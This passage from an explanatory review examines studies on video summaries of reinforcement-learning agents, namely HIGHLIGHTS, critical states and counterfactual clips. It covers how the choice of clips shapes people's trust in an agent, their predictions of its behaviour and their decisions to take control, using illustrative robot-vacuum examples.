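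If people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, an odds ratio of 2.38 would raise that to about 78%, and one of 5.15 to about 89%. The advantage of HIGHLIGHTS over random clips was therefore useful, though smaller than its advantage over first clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped most with the hardest choice, between two agents whose average scores differed by only 470 points.

The first clips probably misled people. If participants had been right 90% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS, an odds ratio of 12 would put them at about 43% with the first clips, which is worse than guessing. The first clips did the most harm when participants compared the weakest agent with the strongest, which should have been the easiest pair. Participants often described the strongest agent's opening moves as risky, and Amir and Amir suspect that this put them off. A person who judges an agent by its first few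 minutes may make the same mistake.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. They were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with HIGHLIGHTS on the hardest pair of agents, where their choices improved, and on the easiest, where the improvement was not significant. Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short video has shown them enough because they don't know what it left out.

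Participants also rated which of two videos of the same agent helped them more, from 1 (the alternative) to 7 (HIGHLIGHTS), with 4 as neutral. In the first experiment, the median rating was 6 against first clips and 5 against random clips, but the preference was statistically significant only for videos of the strongest agent. In the second, people showed no significant preference between HIGHLIGHTS and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, so a developer who relied on these ratings would have missed the improvement on the hardest pair.

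These results come from three agents that differed only in how long they had trained. Each agent seems to have had a single HIGHLIGHTS video, while different participants could see different random clips, so one lucky selection of HIGHLIGHTS clips could have affected many choices. On the hardest pair, for instance, participants often explained their choice by saying that a ghost ate the weakest agent in its HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video. Another set of five clips might not have shown this.

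Reading the average scores is a simpler way to get every answer right. The experiments show that people can recover some of this information from clips when they aren't given the scores. They don't show that clips help when the score leaves out something a buyer cares about, which is when the buyer would need them more.

In a later test, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos again made better choices than people who saw random clips. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, recruited 134 crowd workers and used neural-network agents trained on different reward functions. They prepared ten sets of random clips so that one unusually good or bad set couldn't decide the result. Adding saliency maps to the clips mostly made no significant difference.

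### When the agent's own estimates are wrong

HIGHLIGHTS uses the agent's existing Q-values to identify the important moments, so nobody has to label anything. But if those Q-values are wrong about a danger, HIGHLIGHTS will also give that danger the wrong importance.

Suppose a second vacuum mistakes a black rug for a drop and the top of the stairs for ordinary floor. The table compares its Q-values with the average rewards it would actually get.

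| Moment | Agent's estimates: drive on / turn back | Importance by those estimates | True values: drive on / turn back | Importance by true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the stairs | 15 / 14 | 1 | −30 / 14 | 44 |
| Edge of the black rug | −30 / 14 | 44 | 15 / 14 | 1 |
| Crumbs ahead, battery at 12% | 3 / 20 | 17 | 3 / 20 | 17 |

If the video has room for two clips, HIGHLIGHTS shows the rug and the low battery. The buyer sees a vacuum that backs away from the rug and goes home before its battery runs out, and may well conclude that it is careful. But the vacuum would drive on at the stairs, because it estimates 15 points for driving on and 14 for turning back. This misestimate causes the fall and also keeps the stairs out of the video, because the two estimates are so close. The summary is therefore least reliable about the failures that the agent doesn't predict.

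Amir and Amir acknowledge that poor agents may not recognise the states that people would consider important. This may be why participants clearly preferred HIGHLIGHTS only for the strongest agent, but the weaker agents also had fewer skills to show, which could also explain the preference. The experiments can't separate the two explanations, and none of the agents had a planted false belief like the vacuum's, so we can't tell from these results how often a buyer would be fooled.

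As one remedy, Amir and Amir propose combining the importance scores of several agents. This would help if the other agents had learned to avoid the stairs, but agents trained in the same rooms could easily make the same mistake. A developer could also look for moments when an agent received much less reward than it had expected. That would reveal the mistake about the stairs, but only if the vacuum fell during the recorded runs.

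The lowest Q-value can also be unreliable, because a trained agent may have avoided some actions so consistently that it never learned their value. Huber and colleagues had this problem with the Atari version of the game, which has nine possible actions, some of them almost interchangeable. Two of their three agents were clearly biased against certain actions. The Q-values for those actions could be arbitrarily low, which made the gap between the best and worst actions a poor guide to the situation. The researchers instead measured the gap between the best and second-best actions. *I Don't Think So* (2021), which selects clips where two agents would act differently, used the same measure for its HIGHLIGHTS baseline.

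The new measure also has a weakness, because it can make a dangerous situation look unimportant when there are two safe options. Suppose the vacuum at the stairs can turn left for 14 points, turn right for 13.5 or drive on for −30. The gap between best and worst is 44, but the gap between best and second-best is only 0.5.

### Dramatic clips and ordinary performance

Even with perfect Q-values, a summary made of high-stakes moments is an unrepresentative sample of an agent's behavior. A robot vacuum may spend 99% of its time on carpet but appear in the video only at the stairs. An owner who watches five clips of it nearly falling could decide that it is reckless, or that it is superb, without learning how much dust it picks up. The summary also can't show failures that never occurred in the simulations, and 50 simulations would probably miss a fall that happens once in a thousand runs.

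Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tested how the choice of moments shown changes people's impressions of an agent. They trained three agents on Frogger, in which a frog must cross a busy road and then a river. One agent played well. Another detected cars from so far away that it was too cautious and often ran out of moves. The third avoided the water so strongly that it never crossed the river. Crowd workers, who believed the players were human, watched short videos of all three side by side. Each person saw six of eleven kinds of video, picked at random. The researchers kept the answers of 77 of the 82 participants.

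Participants rated how strongly they agreed that each player could reach advanced levels and that each needed help. Sequeira and Gervasio compared the three players' ratings, relative to one another, with the levels the players had reached and the lives they had lost. In the table, 0 means that impressions matched the facts and 1 means that they were as different as possible. A moment is "favourable" if the agent estimates its value to be at least as high as that of any possible next state, and "adverse" if the agent estimates its value to be no higher than that of any possible next state.

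| Moments in the video | Mismatch on reaching advanced levels | Mismatch on needing help |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Favourable | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Adverse | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Half favourable, half adverse | 0.10 | 0.04 |

From frequent moments, people could judge accurately how far the players would get but only poorly who needed help, and rare moments had the opposite effect. A mix of the two worked well for both questions. More variety did not always help. A video with one clip of each of six types produced mismatches of 0.52 and 0.24, and the researchers think that so many kinds of moment may have confused people. The figures depend on how the researchers converted ratings into probabilities, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

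None of the eleven videos used the HIGHLIGHTS measure, so the study can't show how much distortion HIGHLIGHTS causes. Distortion is a concern because high-stakes moments are probably rarer than average for most agents. But the Pacman participants ranked agents better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, which show ordinary play. A distortion that affects two agents equally may do little harm when people only have to choose between them, but it matters more when they have to predict how one agent will normally perform.

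Telling viewers what they are watching might reduce the problem. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding a short description of what the clips show, along with figures on the agent's overall performance. Amir and Amir also want summaries to show how likely each situation is. For the vacuum, a caption such as "moments like this take up 1% of its time" would be very easy to add. Neither study tested such captions.

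### How viewers fill in what they have not seen

A summary shows a few hundred states at most, so viewers have to work out how the agent would act in the rest. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways viewers might do this. Someone who sees a robot vacuum head for its dock with the battery at 12% may expect the same at 11%, because the situations are alike. This is imitation learning, which copies actions from similar cases. Another viewer may infer that the vacuum's goal is to avoid getting stranded, and predict that it will also turn back at 30% if the dock is far away. Inferring a goal from actions is called inverse reinforcement learning.

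The two viewers need different examples. For the first, Lage and colleagues chose states that best helped a similarity-based program predict the agent's other actions. For the second, they chose sequences that narrowed down which rewards the agent could be pursuing. In computer simulations, a program usually reconstructed the agent's policy most accurately from the summary made for the method it used.

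The researchers then recruited 147 crowd workers and randomly gave each person one kind of summary in one of two settings. One setting was a simulator of HIV treatment, in which an agent reads six blood measurements and switches two drugs on or off. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, drugs and measurements. The other setting was a grid of coloured tiles, where the agent gains or loses points depending on the colour it steps on. Participants passed a quiz, practised on three questions, and then predicted the agent's action in nine states that the summary didn't include. They could earn a bonus of up to $1 for good predictions.

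| | HIV treatment | Coloured grid |
|---|---|---|
| Described copying from similar cases | 78% | 15% |
| Described inferring a goal | One participant | 27% |
| Correct with the similarity-based summary | 45% | 38% |
| Correct with the goal-based summary | 33% | 37% |
| Chance level | 25% | 20% |

Matching a summary to its viewers' reasoning helped in one of the two settings. In the HIV setting, nearly everyone whose method was clear had copied from similar cases, and the summary designed for that method raised accuracy by 12 percentage points. In the grid setting, the choice of summary made no significant difference, even among people who said they had inferred a goal. Lage and colleagues had picked summaries and test questions for which a mismatch made the computer programs perform much worse, so the 12-point gain may be larger than designers should expect elsewhere.

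In the grid, people's accuracy seemed to depend more on how they reasoned than on which examples they saw. Those who described inferring a goal got 66% right, against 27% for those who described copying. These groups had only 20 and 11 people, and participants weren't assigned a method, so those who inferred a goal may simply have understood the task better. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the middle of the screen, although they had been told in the instructions that only the colours of the tiles mattered.

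HIGHLIGHTS doesn't depend on any assumption about how viewers reason, which Huber and colleagues consider an advantage. The likely drawback is that viewers who predict by copying from similar cases see only dramatic ones. Five clips of an agent at the stairs don't show them what it does on the carpet on an ordinary day, whereas viewers who infer its goal can at least guess. Designers who don't know how their viewers reason could look for a summary that works for both kinds. In simulations without human participants, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, found that some summaries worked better than others when the viewer's reasoning didn't match the kind the summary was designed for. This was true in a small Pacman game and the HIV simulator, but they found no such summaries in the coloured grid.

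## Deciding whether to deploy one agent and when to take over

Someone judging a single agent has to decide whether it is good enough to use and, if they will be supervising it, when to take control. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed one display for both decisions and tested it on crowd workers in two studies. The display shows how the agent acts in its critical states, the situations where its choice of action matters a great deal.

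As with HIGHLIGHTS, the idea is that the choice of action hardly matters in most states. *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (Huang, 2019), a doctoral thesis that also reports the two studies, gives a simple example. A robot on a grid can move only up or right, and one of two goals earns it more reward. Its only critical state is the square where moving up is much better than moving right. It has no strong preference in any other state, so that one square sums up its policy.

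### How to find critical states

Huang and colleagues give two definitions. One uses entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choice of action is:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log_2 \pi(a\mid s)$$

With four actions, the entropy is 2 bits if the agent picks each equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. A state is critical if its entropy is below a chosen threshold. This only works for agents that act randomly when the choice of action matters little. Ordinary training can produce an agent that always takes the same action in a given state, even when the others are just as good, and then every state looks critical. The researchers therefore used maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for random behaviour to the reward at every step. An agent trained this way acts less randomly only where random actions would lose it more reward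 than the bonus adds.

The other definition compares the best action with the average one. If $\bar{Q}(s)$ is the mean Q-value of all the actions in state $s$, and $t$ is the threshold, the state is critical if

$$\max_{a} Q^{\pi}(s,a) > \bar{Q}(s) + t$$

This was more reliable in practice because an agent can collect the randomness bonus by exploiting quirks of its environment. For instance, if a car's wheels turn no further than 30 degrees, an agent can vary its commands between 31 and 90 degrees so that they look random, while the wheels always turn the full 30 degrees.

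The measure used to select clips affects which moments a viewer sees. The table compares two states with four actions each. It includes the HIGHLIGHTS measure (best minus worst) and the gap between the best and second-best actions, which *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) used. The entropy figures assume the agent picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$.

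| Measure | Q-values 10, 9, 9, 2 | Q-values 10, 2, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 8 | 8 |
| Best minus mean | 2.5 | 6 |
| Best minus second-best | 1 | 8 |
| Entropy | 1.41 bits | 0.01 bits |

An agent acting at random would usually do well in a state whose four actions are worth 10, 9, 9 and 2, but badly in one where they are worth 10, 2, 2 and 2. Best minus worst gives both states a score of 8. Best minus mean gives them 2.5 and 6, so with a threshold of 4 only the second state is critical. But averaging can also hide a rare disastrous action. If a car has 200 steering actions, 199 worth 10 points and one worth −100, best minus worst is 110 and best minus mean is only 0.55.

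Low entropy shows that an agent has a firm preference, but its choice may still have little effect on the reward. *CARL* (2025) measured this effect for a language-model agent that answers questions by searching for information. The researchers resampled the agent's actions in 294 states and recorded how much the final reward varied. The choice of action made almost no difference in more than half of the states and a large difference in about 10%. The states where the choice mattered a lot had higher entropy than those where it mattered little, so a rule that picks low-entropy states would tend to pick the wrong moments for this agent.

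*Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) offers a newer definition, in which a state is critical if a small disturbance to the action can turn a likely success into a likely failure. A second neural network learns to find the most damaging disturbance within a fixed limit. For a car passing through a narrow gap, this definition probably reflects a supervisor's worry better than a comparison with random steering, which would be dangerous on almost any road.

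### What the viewer should conclude

Huang and colleagues want users to compare the agent's critical states with the ones they would pick themselves. This comparison can reveal three kinds of error. The vacuum examples are added for illustration.

| Error | Name in the paper | For the vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| Missing critical state | False negative | The stairs don't appear |
| Spurious critical state | False positive | The vacuum firmly backs away from a harmless rug |
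| Wrongly handled critical state | Incorrect action | The vacuum treats the stairs as critical and drives on |

The vacuum in the earlier example mistakes a black rug for a drop and the top of the stairs for ordinary floor. Its Q-value for the best action exceeds its mean Q-value by 22 at the rug and by 0.5 at the stairs, so the display includes the rug and omits the stairs, as HIGHLIGHTS would. But a buyer who knows that the clips show what the agent treats as important can ask why they include the rug and not the stairs.

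A user who spots any of the three errors can decline to deploy the agent. If nothing looks wrong, the user deploys it and supervises. While supervising, the user can ignore states they consider unimportant, and can trust the agent in important states similar to those where they have seen it act well. If the agent reaches an important state that the display did not include, the user should take control immediately.

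This reasoning can fail because a display has room for only some of the agent's critical states, and users can't tell from the clips whether a missing state was just left out of the selection. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method puts a heavy burden on users, who need to know the task well and guess correctly which other states the agent treats as critical. They also leave open what to do about an agent that performs well in training but has odd critical states, though they suspect it will fail in unfamiliar conditions and doesn't deserve trust.

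### Pong: how people react to each kind of error

The first study tested whether people draw these conclusions. It used Pong because the critical moments are obvious. They occur when the ball is close to the agent's paddle and heading towards it. The researchers put together the sets of critical states by hand, with at most one error in each, rather than taking them from a trained agent.

The 72 participants first looked at six game states and said whether taking a particular action was critical in each. They agreed that it was in only two. Each person then saw one of six introductions to the agent. Five were sets of critical states: one correct, one with a state missing, one with a spurious state, one with a mildly spurious state and one with a wrong action. The sixth, the baseline, was a statement that the policy "wins in 95% of cases". Participants then rated the agent on five-point scales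 and said whether they would take control in each of the original six states.

People who saw the agent make a wrong move trusted it much less than those who saw the correct set of critical states. They were also less willing to deploy it and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for all three). Missing or spurious critical states did not lower the ratings significantly, though for spurious states the ratings at least leaned in the expected direction.

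The results on taking control were less clear. People who had seen the wrong action took over significantly more often in one weakly critical state (p < 0.01), and the difference was borderline in one of the two critical states (p = 0.05). Those who had seen missing or spurious states also tended to take over more in the two critical states, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). Almost half of the people who had seen the agent handle similar situations correctly still took control in a critical state, though they tended to do so less than people who had read only the win rate.

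The six groups averaged 12 people each. A comparison of two groups that small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. The study shows that people react strongly to a wrong action, but it was too small to show that they ignore a missing state.

### Driving: two trained agents

The second study used two trained agents in a top-down simulator of motorway driving. Each agent controlled only the steering of a car passing slower traffic. The car couldn't brake, so some crashes were unavoidable. The reward encouraged progress and penalised getting close to other cars, leaving the centre of the lane and steering sharply. One agent trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. Their average crash rates were similar, at one per 700 time steps for the long-trained agent and one per 640 for the short-trained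 agent. But the short-trained agent failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other had learned to handle.

The researchers recorded 10,000 time steps of each agent's driving and kept the 10% of states with the highest criticality. They sorted these into ten clusters of similar states and showed the most critical state from each. The long-trained agent's critical states all looked reasonable, but two of the short-trained agent's were spurious, and its critical states came from simpler situations on average.

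Huang and colleagues split the 60 participants equally among three kinds of introduction: critical states, random states or a one-minute recording. Each participant judged both agents, first rating five statements, including "I would deploy this robot", and then saying on a five-point scale how likely they were to take control in each of nine states, seven of them critical. The researchers defined appropriate trust as trusting the long-trained agent more.

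| | Critical states | One-minute recording | Random states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the two agents | Favoured the long-trained agent on all five statements, significantly on only one | Favoured it less consistently | Similar for both |
| Taking control in the seven critical states | More from the short-trained agent (p = 0.001) | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Only the ratings of agreement with what the agent treated as crucial differed significantly (p = 0.01). People could apparently see that the short-trained agent's priorities were odd, but this didn't lead to a significant difference in their willingness to deploy it. The paper's claim that critical states help people decide whether to deploy an agent is therefore based on a trend that wasn't statistically significant.

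The evidence on taking control is stronger, though probably not as strong as the p-values suggest. The analysis pooled 840 answers, with each of 60 people giving seven answers about each of two agents. The published degrees of freedom, 777, fit a model that adjusts for how readily each person takes over in general but otherwise treats their answers as independent. Someone who has decided that the short-trained agent is bad will probably give the same answer in all seven states, so the answers carry less information than independent ones would.

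It is also unclear how many of the takeovers were needed. The short-trained agent was known to fail in at least two of the seven states, but the pooled result gives equal credit for takeovers in states it could handle. People who saw critical states took control from both agents less often, which the researchers interpreted as increased trust. But the long-trained agent also crashed regularly, so some of that extra trust may have been misplaced. The study tested only one pair of agents, so it can't show whether the result would hold for others.

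Sequeira and Gervasio later described the two studies as one, in which two trained policies played Pong, and concluded that critical states enable "an appropriate level of trust". *Explaining robot policies* (Watkins, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by some of the original researchers, recommends critical states for environments with many possible states, but not for conditions that differ from training.

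### Why a missing state counts for less than a wrong move

The Pong participants reacted more to a visible error than to a missing state. This is partly reasonable, because a wrong move is direct evidence that the agent fails, while an agent with no firm preference in a state may still act well there by chance. A fairer comparison would use a missing state and a wrong move that make the agent lose equally often.

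Other research suggests that the visibility of an agent's mistakes also affects how people judge it. In a pilot study of driving agents reported in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025), participants watched a summary of one agent and then had to pick it out from several others. If the summary contained collisions, they tended to match it with scenes of collisions, whatever the agent's speed or lane changes. An omission can also have a strong effect if people see it. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated a system that sometimes failed to detect people in images. Even when the missed people were barely visible, which made the mistake understandable, ratings were only around 70, compared with 95 for perfect detection.

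People don't always overlook what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed medical notes with planted errors. The doctors caught omissions about as often as outright errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Doctors know what a note should contain, which probably makes omissions easier to notice. Someone judging an agent from a handful of clips may not know what the clips should include.

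Huang and colleagues suggest another explanation for the missing state in Pong. Because the game is so simple, people may have assumed that the agent's skill would carry over to situations they hadn't seen.

People who have watched a machine do one task tend to extend their trust or distrust to similar tasks. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, showed 32 people a household robot and a simulated self-driving car. Participants watched each machine succeed twice or fail twice, then rated on a seven-point scale how far they trusted it with those tasks and with others. For the household robot, trust in a task they had watched differed by 0.28 points from trust in a similar task and by 1.78 points from trust in a different kind of task. Returning a ball from above and returning one from below are very similar tasks, so a viewer who has seen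 an agent do one may well assume it can do the other.

But the same pattern appeared with the car, so it isn't limited to simple games. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) likewise found that people expect an AI agent's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. Simplicity may still add to the effect, since Soh and colleagues found that a household robot's success raised people's expectations more for tasks they considered easier.

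A task's simplicity could also make people judge the errors they see more harshly. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged an AI system less accurate after it made a mistake on a task described as easy than on one described as hard. Pong's simplicity may therefore have made people react more strongly to the wrong move and less strongly to the missing state. If so, the gap between those reactions should be smaller in a harder task.

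The decisions about taking control fit the explanation less well. Almost half of the people who saw only correct actions took over in a critical state, which they would not have done if they had fully trusted the agent to repeat its successes. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare the three errors again in a more complex task. The driving study can't settle it because its short-trained agent had spurious critical states, simpler examples and real failures all at once.

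### When taking over has a price

Whether those Pong participants were wrong to take control depends on the penalty for an unnecessary takeover. Huang and colleagues describe no such penalty. Menkes and colleagues include one in their model of supervision, in which the human can take over for a fixed number of steps $h$ but incurs a penalty $c$ for doing so. Taking over is then worthwhile if the human would earn more than $c$ in extra reward.

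Suppose that, for the vacuum's owner, stepping in is as bad as losing 2 points, and that driving off the stairs is 44 points worse than turning back. An owner who always turns the vacuum round safely should step in whenever the chance of a fall is above 2 in 44, about 4.5%, so even an owner who is 95% sure that the vacuum will stop should take over. If stepping in is as bad as losing 10 points, the chance of a fall has to be above about 23%.

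The human may also do the job badly. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in operating robots by remote control supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks. They tended to take over when its progress stalled, and their corrections were often poor compared with a fully trained policy's actions. A supervisor therefore needs to know where the agent is worse than they are, which a list of important situations doesn't show.

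Menkes and colleagues tried to choose clips that would help with this. For each candidate summary, they trained a program to imitate the agent from those clips alone, then measured how well the program predicted the agent's actions in other recordings. A search algorithm combined and varied the best summaries to find one with a high score. The test agent drove well in three of four motorway lanes. In the leftmost lane, it switched to a policy that only accelerated or only braked.

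The 160 participants watched a summary of either five high-scoring or five low-scoring runs. They then saw ten pairs of paused driving scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take control. Five pairs had a right answer, a scene in which the agent was about to drive badly, and only those were scored. People who had watched the high-scoring runs chose better (p = 0.02) and were more likely to recognise that the agent needed help in the left lane.

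The study compared the method with a deliberately poor summary, so it doesn't show that the method beats random clips or critical states. Participants also had to take over in exactly one scene of each pair, so the study can't show whether better clips would prevent unnecessary takeovers like those in Pong.

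## Predicting success in conditions the agent was not trained in

Suppose a robot vacuum has trained only on cleans that started in the hall, and its owner now wants to start it in the bedroom. Clips from its training runs can't show what it does in a room it never entered. At a 2021 workshop, Frost and colleagues proposed moving the agent somewhere unfamiliar and then recording what it does. They tested these clips on crowd workers in two tasks. The new clips led to better answers than ordinary ones in one task and made no significant difference in the other. People did not clearly do better in either task than someone who ignored the clips would have.

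### Moving the agent before recording it

The method adds one step to the usual way of making clips:

1. Run the trained agent in its training environment and pause it at a random moment.
2. Let a second program, the exploration policy, take over for a fixed number of steps and steer to a place where the agent seldom or never goes.
3. Hand control back to the agent and record the rest of the run.
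4. Show people the recordings, starting from the handover.

Frost and colleagues call the places where the handover happens "counterfactual states" because each clip shows what the agent would do if it ended up there. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019) uses the same term for what counterfactual images, a different tool, show.

The exploration policy moves only by actions the environment permits, so every position it gets to is reachable. A simulator could instead place the agent directly at a new starting point, but the agent could never reach many of the positions a simulator allows, such as inside a sealed room. Its behaviour there is weak evidence of how it will perform in use.

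To decide where the exploration policy should go, Frost and colleagues consider what makes one run more likely than another. The probability of a run $\tau$ is

$$p(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where $p_0$ is the probability of the starting state, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and the last term is the probability that an action leads to a particular next state. The policy stays the same between training and use. If actions also have the same effects, the only difference is in $p_0$. Clips that start from the right mixture of states will then show the same mixture of behaviour that the agent will produce in use.

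For this mixture, Frost and colleagues assume that all reachable states are equally likely. A developer who knows more can narrow the set, for instance to states within a certain distance of those the agent visited in training. A state also includes more than the agent's position. A vacuum that an exploration policy has driven to the bedroom has less battery than one that starts there, so clips that cover every room may still miss the combination of room and battery level that matters.

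### Which changes the clips can prepare people for

The formula helps explain why the method should work for only some of the five types of shift. The easiest case is a new starting point within the agent's reach (shift A), because only $p_0$ changes and the exploration policy can get there. If the agent couldn't reach the starting point in training (shift B), the exploration policy can't reach it either, so the clips are unlikely to help.

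A slight change of layout (shift C) technically creates new states. Clips from training remain informative only if the agent's internal representation hardly changes, so that it acts as it did before.

This condition is probably the hardest to check, because a change that looks trivial to a person may greatly affect the agent's performance. A developer who assumed that Blüml and colleagues' changes to Atari games were of type C would have been badly wrong.

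When actions have different effects everywhere (shift D), the clips probably won't help, because runs will differ from those in training even if they start from the same spot. When the effects change in only a few spots (shift E), the clips can still show what happens afterward. For example, if a sliding rug carries the vacuum under the bed, a clip that starts under the bed shows what the vacuum does next.

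### Recognising the agent in an unfamiliar room

Frost and colleagues tested only shift A, in a four-room grid where the agent had to reach a goal square. The participants were US crowd workers with high approval ratings from past jobs. Each person watched ten clips and then answered ten questions.

The study used three kinds of clips. The first showed randomly chosen runs from the agent's usual starting room. The second showed runs from the same room that contained critical states, which the researchers picked by low entropy, one of the two measures Huang and colleagues had proposed. The third showed runs from the new starting points.

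In the first task, the agent was trained starting in the top-left room and usually reached the goal from there. In the questions, it started in a different room and usually failed. (The paper calls this room bottom-right in one sentence and top-right in the next.) Participants saw the agent's situation in that room and then three videos of what might happen next. One showed what the agent did. The other two showed policies the researchers had written by hand, one that always reached the goal and one that failed in a way that looked clearly different from the agent's own failures.

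| Clips shown | Picked the agent's real continuation | Correctly predicted success or failure (second task) |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4% (10 people) | 63% (19 people) |
| Runs with critical states | 14.6% (10 people) | 64% (17 people) |
| Runs from new starting points | 36.4% (10 people) | 69% (21 people) |
| Chance level | 33.3% | 50% |

The new clips did significantly better than the other two kinds (p < 0.05). But Frost and colleagues acknowledge that 36.4% is only marginally above guessing, and a calculation that isn't in their paper suggests that the difference may be due to chance. If all 100 answers were independent guesses, the expected score would be 33.3%, with a standard error of 4.7 percentage points. The group's score is 3 points above that, well within one standard error. With the design effect of 2.8 from the earlier example of ten answers per person, the standard error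 would be nearly 8 points.

Some answers also seem to be missing. Ten people answering ten questions each would give 100 answers, so every score should be a whole percentage, but two of the three published scores are 14.58% and 36.38%.

The paper doesn't give individual scores, so the average may also hide large differences between people. A score of 36% could come from ten people who all guessed, or from three or four who understood the agent and six or seven who got nearly everything wrong. The first case would call for a better tool, and the second perhaps for better instructions.

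### Why people did worse than guessing

People who know nothing about an agent should pick the right video about a third of the time, so the other two groups must have been drawn to a wrong video to score 4%.

The most likely explanation is that the clips led these two groups to expect success. Runs from the top-left room usually ended at the goal, so both groups had seen an agent that nearly always succeeded. They then had to choose between one video in which it succeeded and two in which it failed, and picking the success was wrong every time. This is an inference from the experiment's design, because Frost and colleagues report how often people chose correctly but not which wrong videos they chose. If this is right, nearly all the wrong answers from people who watched random runs should have been the video in which the agent succeeded.

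Frost and colleagues say that the ordinary clips seem to have misled people. Separately, they observe that many participants arrived with assumptions, for instance that an agent always does the same thing in the same situation, or that an agent that does well in one situation probably does well everywhere. The second assumption would lead people to choose the successful video. But the researchers present these as anecdotal observations about why people struggled in the study as a whole. They didn't measure the assumptions or check whether the people who held them scored worse.

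Choosing the successful video was also reasonable. Someone who has watched ten successes and no failures has little reason to expect a failure in similar conditions, and even less to expect one particular kind of failure. The low scores are therefore better evidence of a problem with the clips than with the viewers' judgment, because the clips gave viewers no way to find the right answer and a good reason to prefer a wrong one.

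*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) describes the same kind of inference for language models. It defines a "human generalization function", which gives a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly after the person has seen its answer to another. People use these beliefs to decide which questions to give the model, so a model that is better at every question can still do worse in use.

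The same thing could happen with two vacuums. The first finishes cleaning the hall 90% of the time and the bedroom 10% of the time. Its owner sees it get stuck in the hall once or twice, becomes wary and uses it only there, so it finishes 90% of its cleans overall. The second finishes the hall 100% of the time and the bedroom 20% of the time. Its owner never sees it fail in the hall and runs it equally often in both rooms, so it finishes 60% overall. The second vacuum is better in each room but finishes a smaller share of its cleans, because its owner wrongly assumes from its success in the hall that it will also do well in the bedroom.

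Two rooms in the same grid look almost identical, so people probably found it especially natural to expect the agent to perform similarly in both, as participants in Soh and colleagues' study did for similar tasks.

### When knowing the goal doesn't help

In the coloured grid that Lage and colleagues used, people who said they had inferred the agent's goal made the best predictions. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught people the policies of two simulated robots, asked them to predict the robots' actions in new grids, and found the same advantage.

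One of the robots was a taxi that had to collect a package and deliver it. The taxi lost one point for each move, lost extra points for crossing mud and earned points at recharge stations. Symbols such as yellow squares replaced the mud and the stations so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about real taxis. Each demonstration narrows down the possible penalties. If the taxi takes two extra steps to avoid mud, for example, then the penalty for crossing the mud must be at least as large as the penalty for two steps. Some participants also saw incorrect runs and had to correct them to match the robot's actual policy. Narayan reports that seeing these errors and explaining their reasoning seemed to help people remember the policy over time.

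But Narayan's grids were new only to the participants. The robots acted optimally in all of them, so anyone who knew a robot's goals could calculate what it would do. In Frost and colleagues' first task, the agent itself faced conditions it could not handle. A viewer who had correctly inferred its goal would have expected it to reach the goal square, and would have picked the wrong video. Knowing an agent's goal is therefore enough to predict its behaviour only where the agent is still competent, and a person judging it for new conditions needs to find out whether it is.

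Narayan's erroneous examples can't provide this information either, because they show mistakes the robot wouldn't make, whereas the clips from new starting points show the agent's actual mistakes.

### Predicting success or failure

In the second task, participants saw the agent in a starting position and predicted whether it would reach the goal. Frost and colleagues used two agents, one that could succeed only from the top-left room and one that could succeed only from the bottom-right. They recorded the ordinary clips of both agents in the top-left room, so those clips showed the first agent succeeding and the second failing. The questions covered all four rooms.

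The three groups got 63%, 64% and 69% right, all above the 50% expected from guessing, with no statistically significant difference between them. Each agent failed from three of the four rooms. If the ten questions were spread as evenly as possible, with two or three per room, a person who always answered "it fails" would have been right 70% to 80% of the time, more often than any of the groups. The paper doesn't report this score or confirm that the questions were spread evenly.

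The explanation for the low scores in the first task can't account for these results. If everyone who saw ordinary clips had expected each agent to do in every room what it had done in the top-left one, they would always have predicted success for the first agent and been right in one room out of four. They would always have predicted failure for the second agent and been right in three out of four. With equal numbers of questions about each agent and each room, they would have averaged 50%. The actual scores of 63% and 64% suggest that some people expected a change of room to make a difference, or were more inclined to predict failure. Separate accuracy figures for cases where the agent succeeded and cases where it failed would show which explanation is right, but Frost and colleagues published only the overall accuracy.

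The result for the new clips is more disappointing, because those clips contained most of the information people needed. If the rooms are equally large, ten random starting points include all four rooms about 78% of the time. A careful viewer could have noticed that the agent reached the goal only when it started in one of the rooms, and used that to answer almost every question correctly. On average, participants answered three in ten questions incorrectly.

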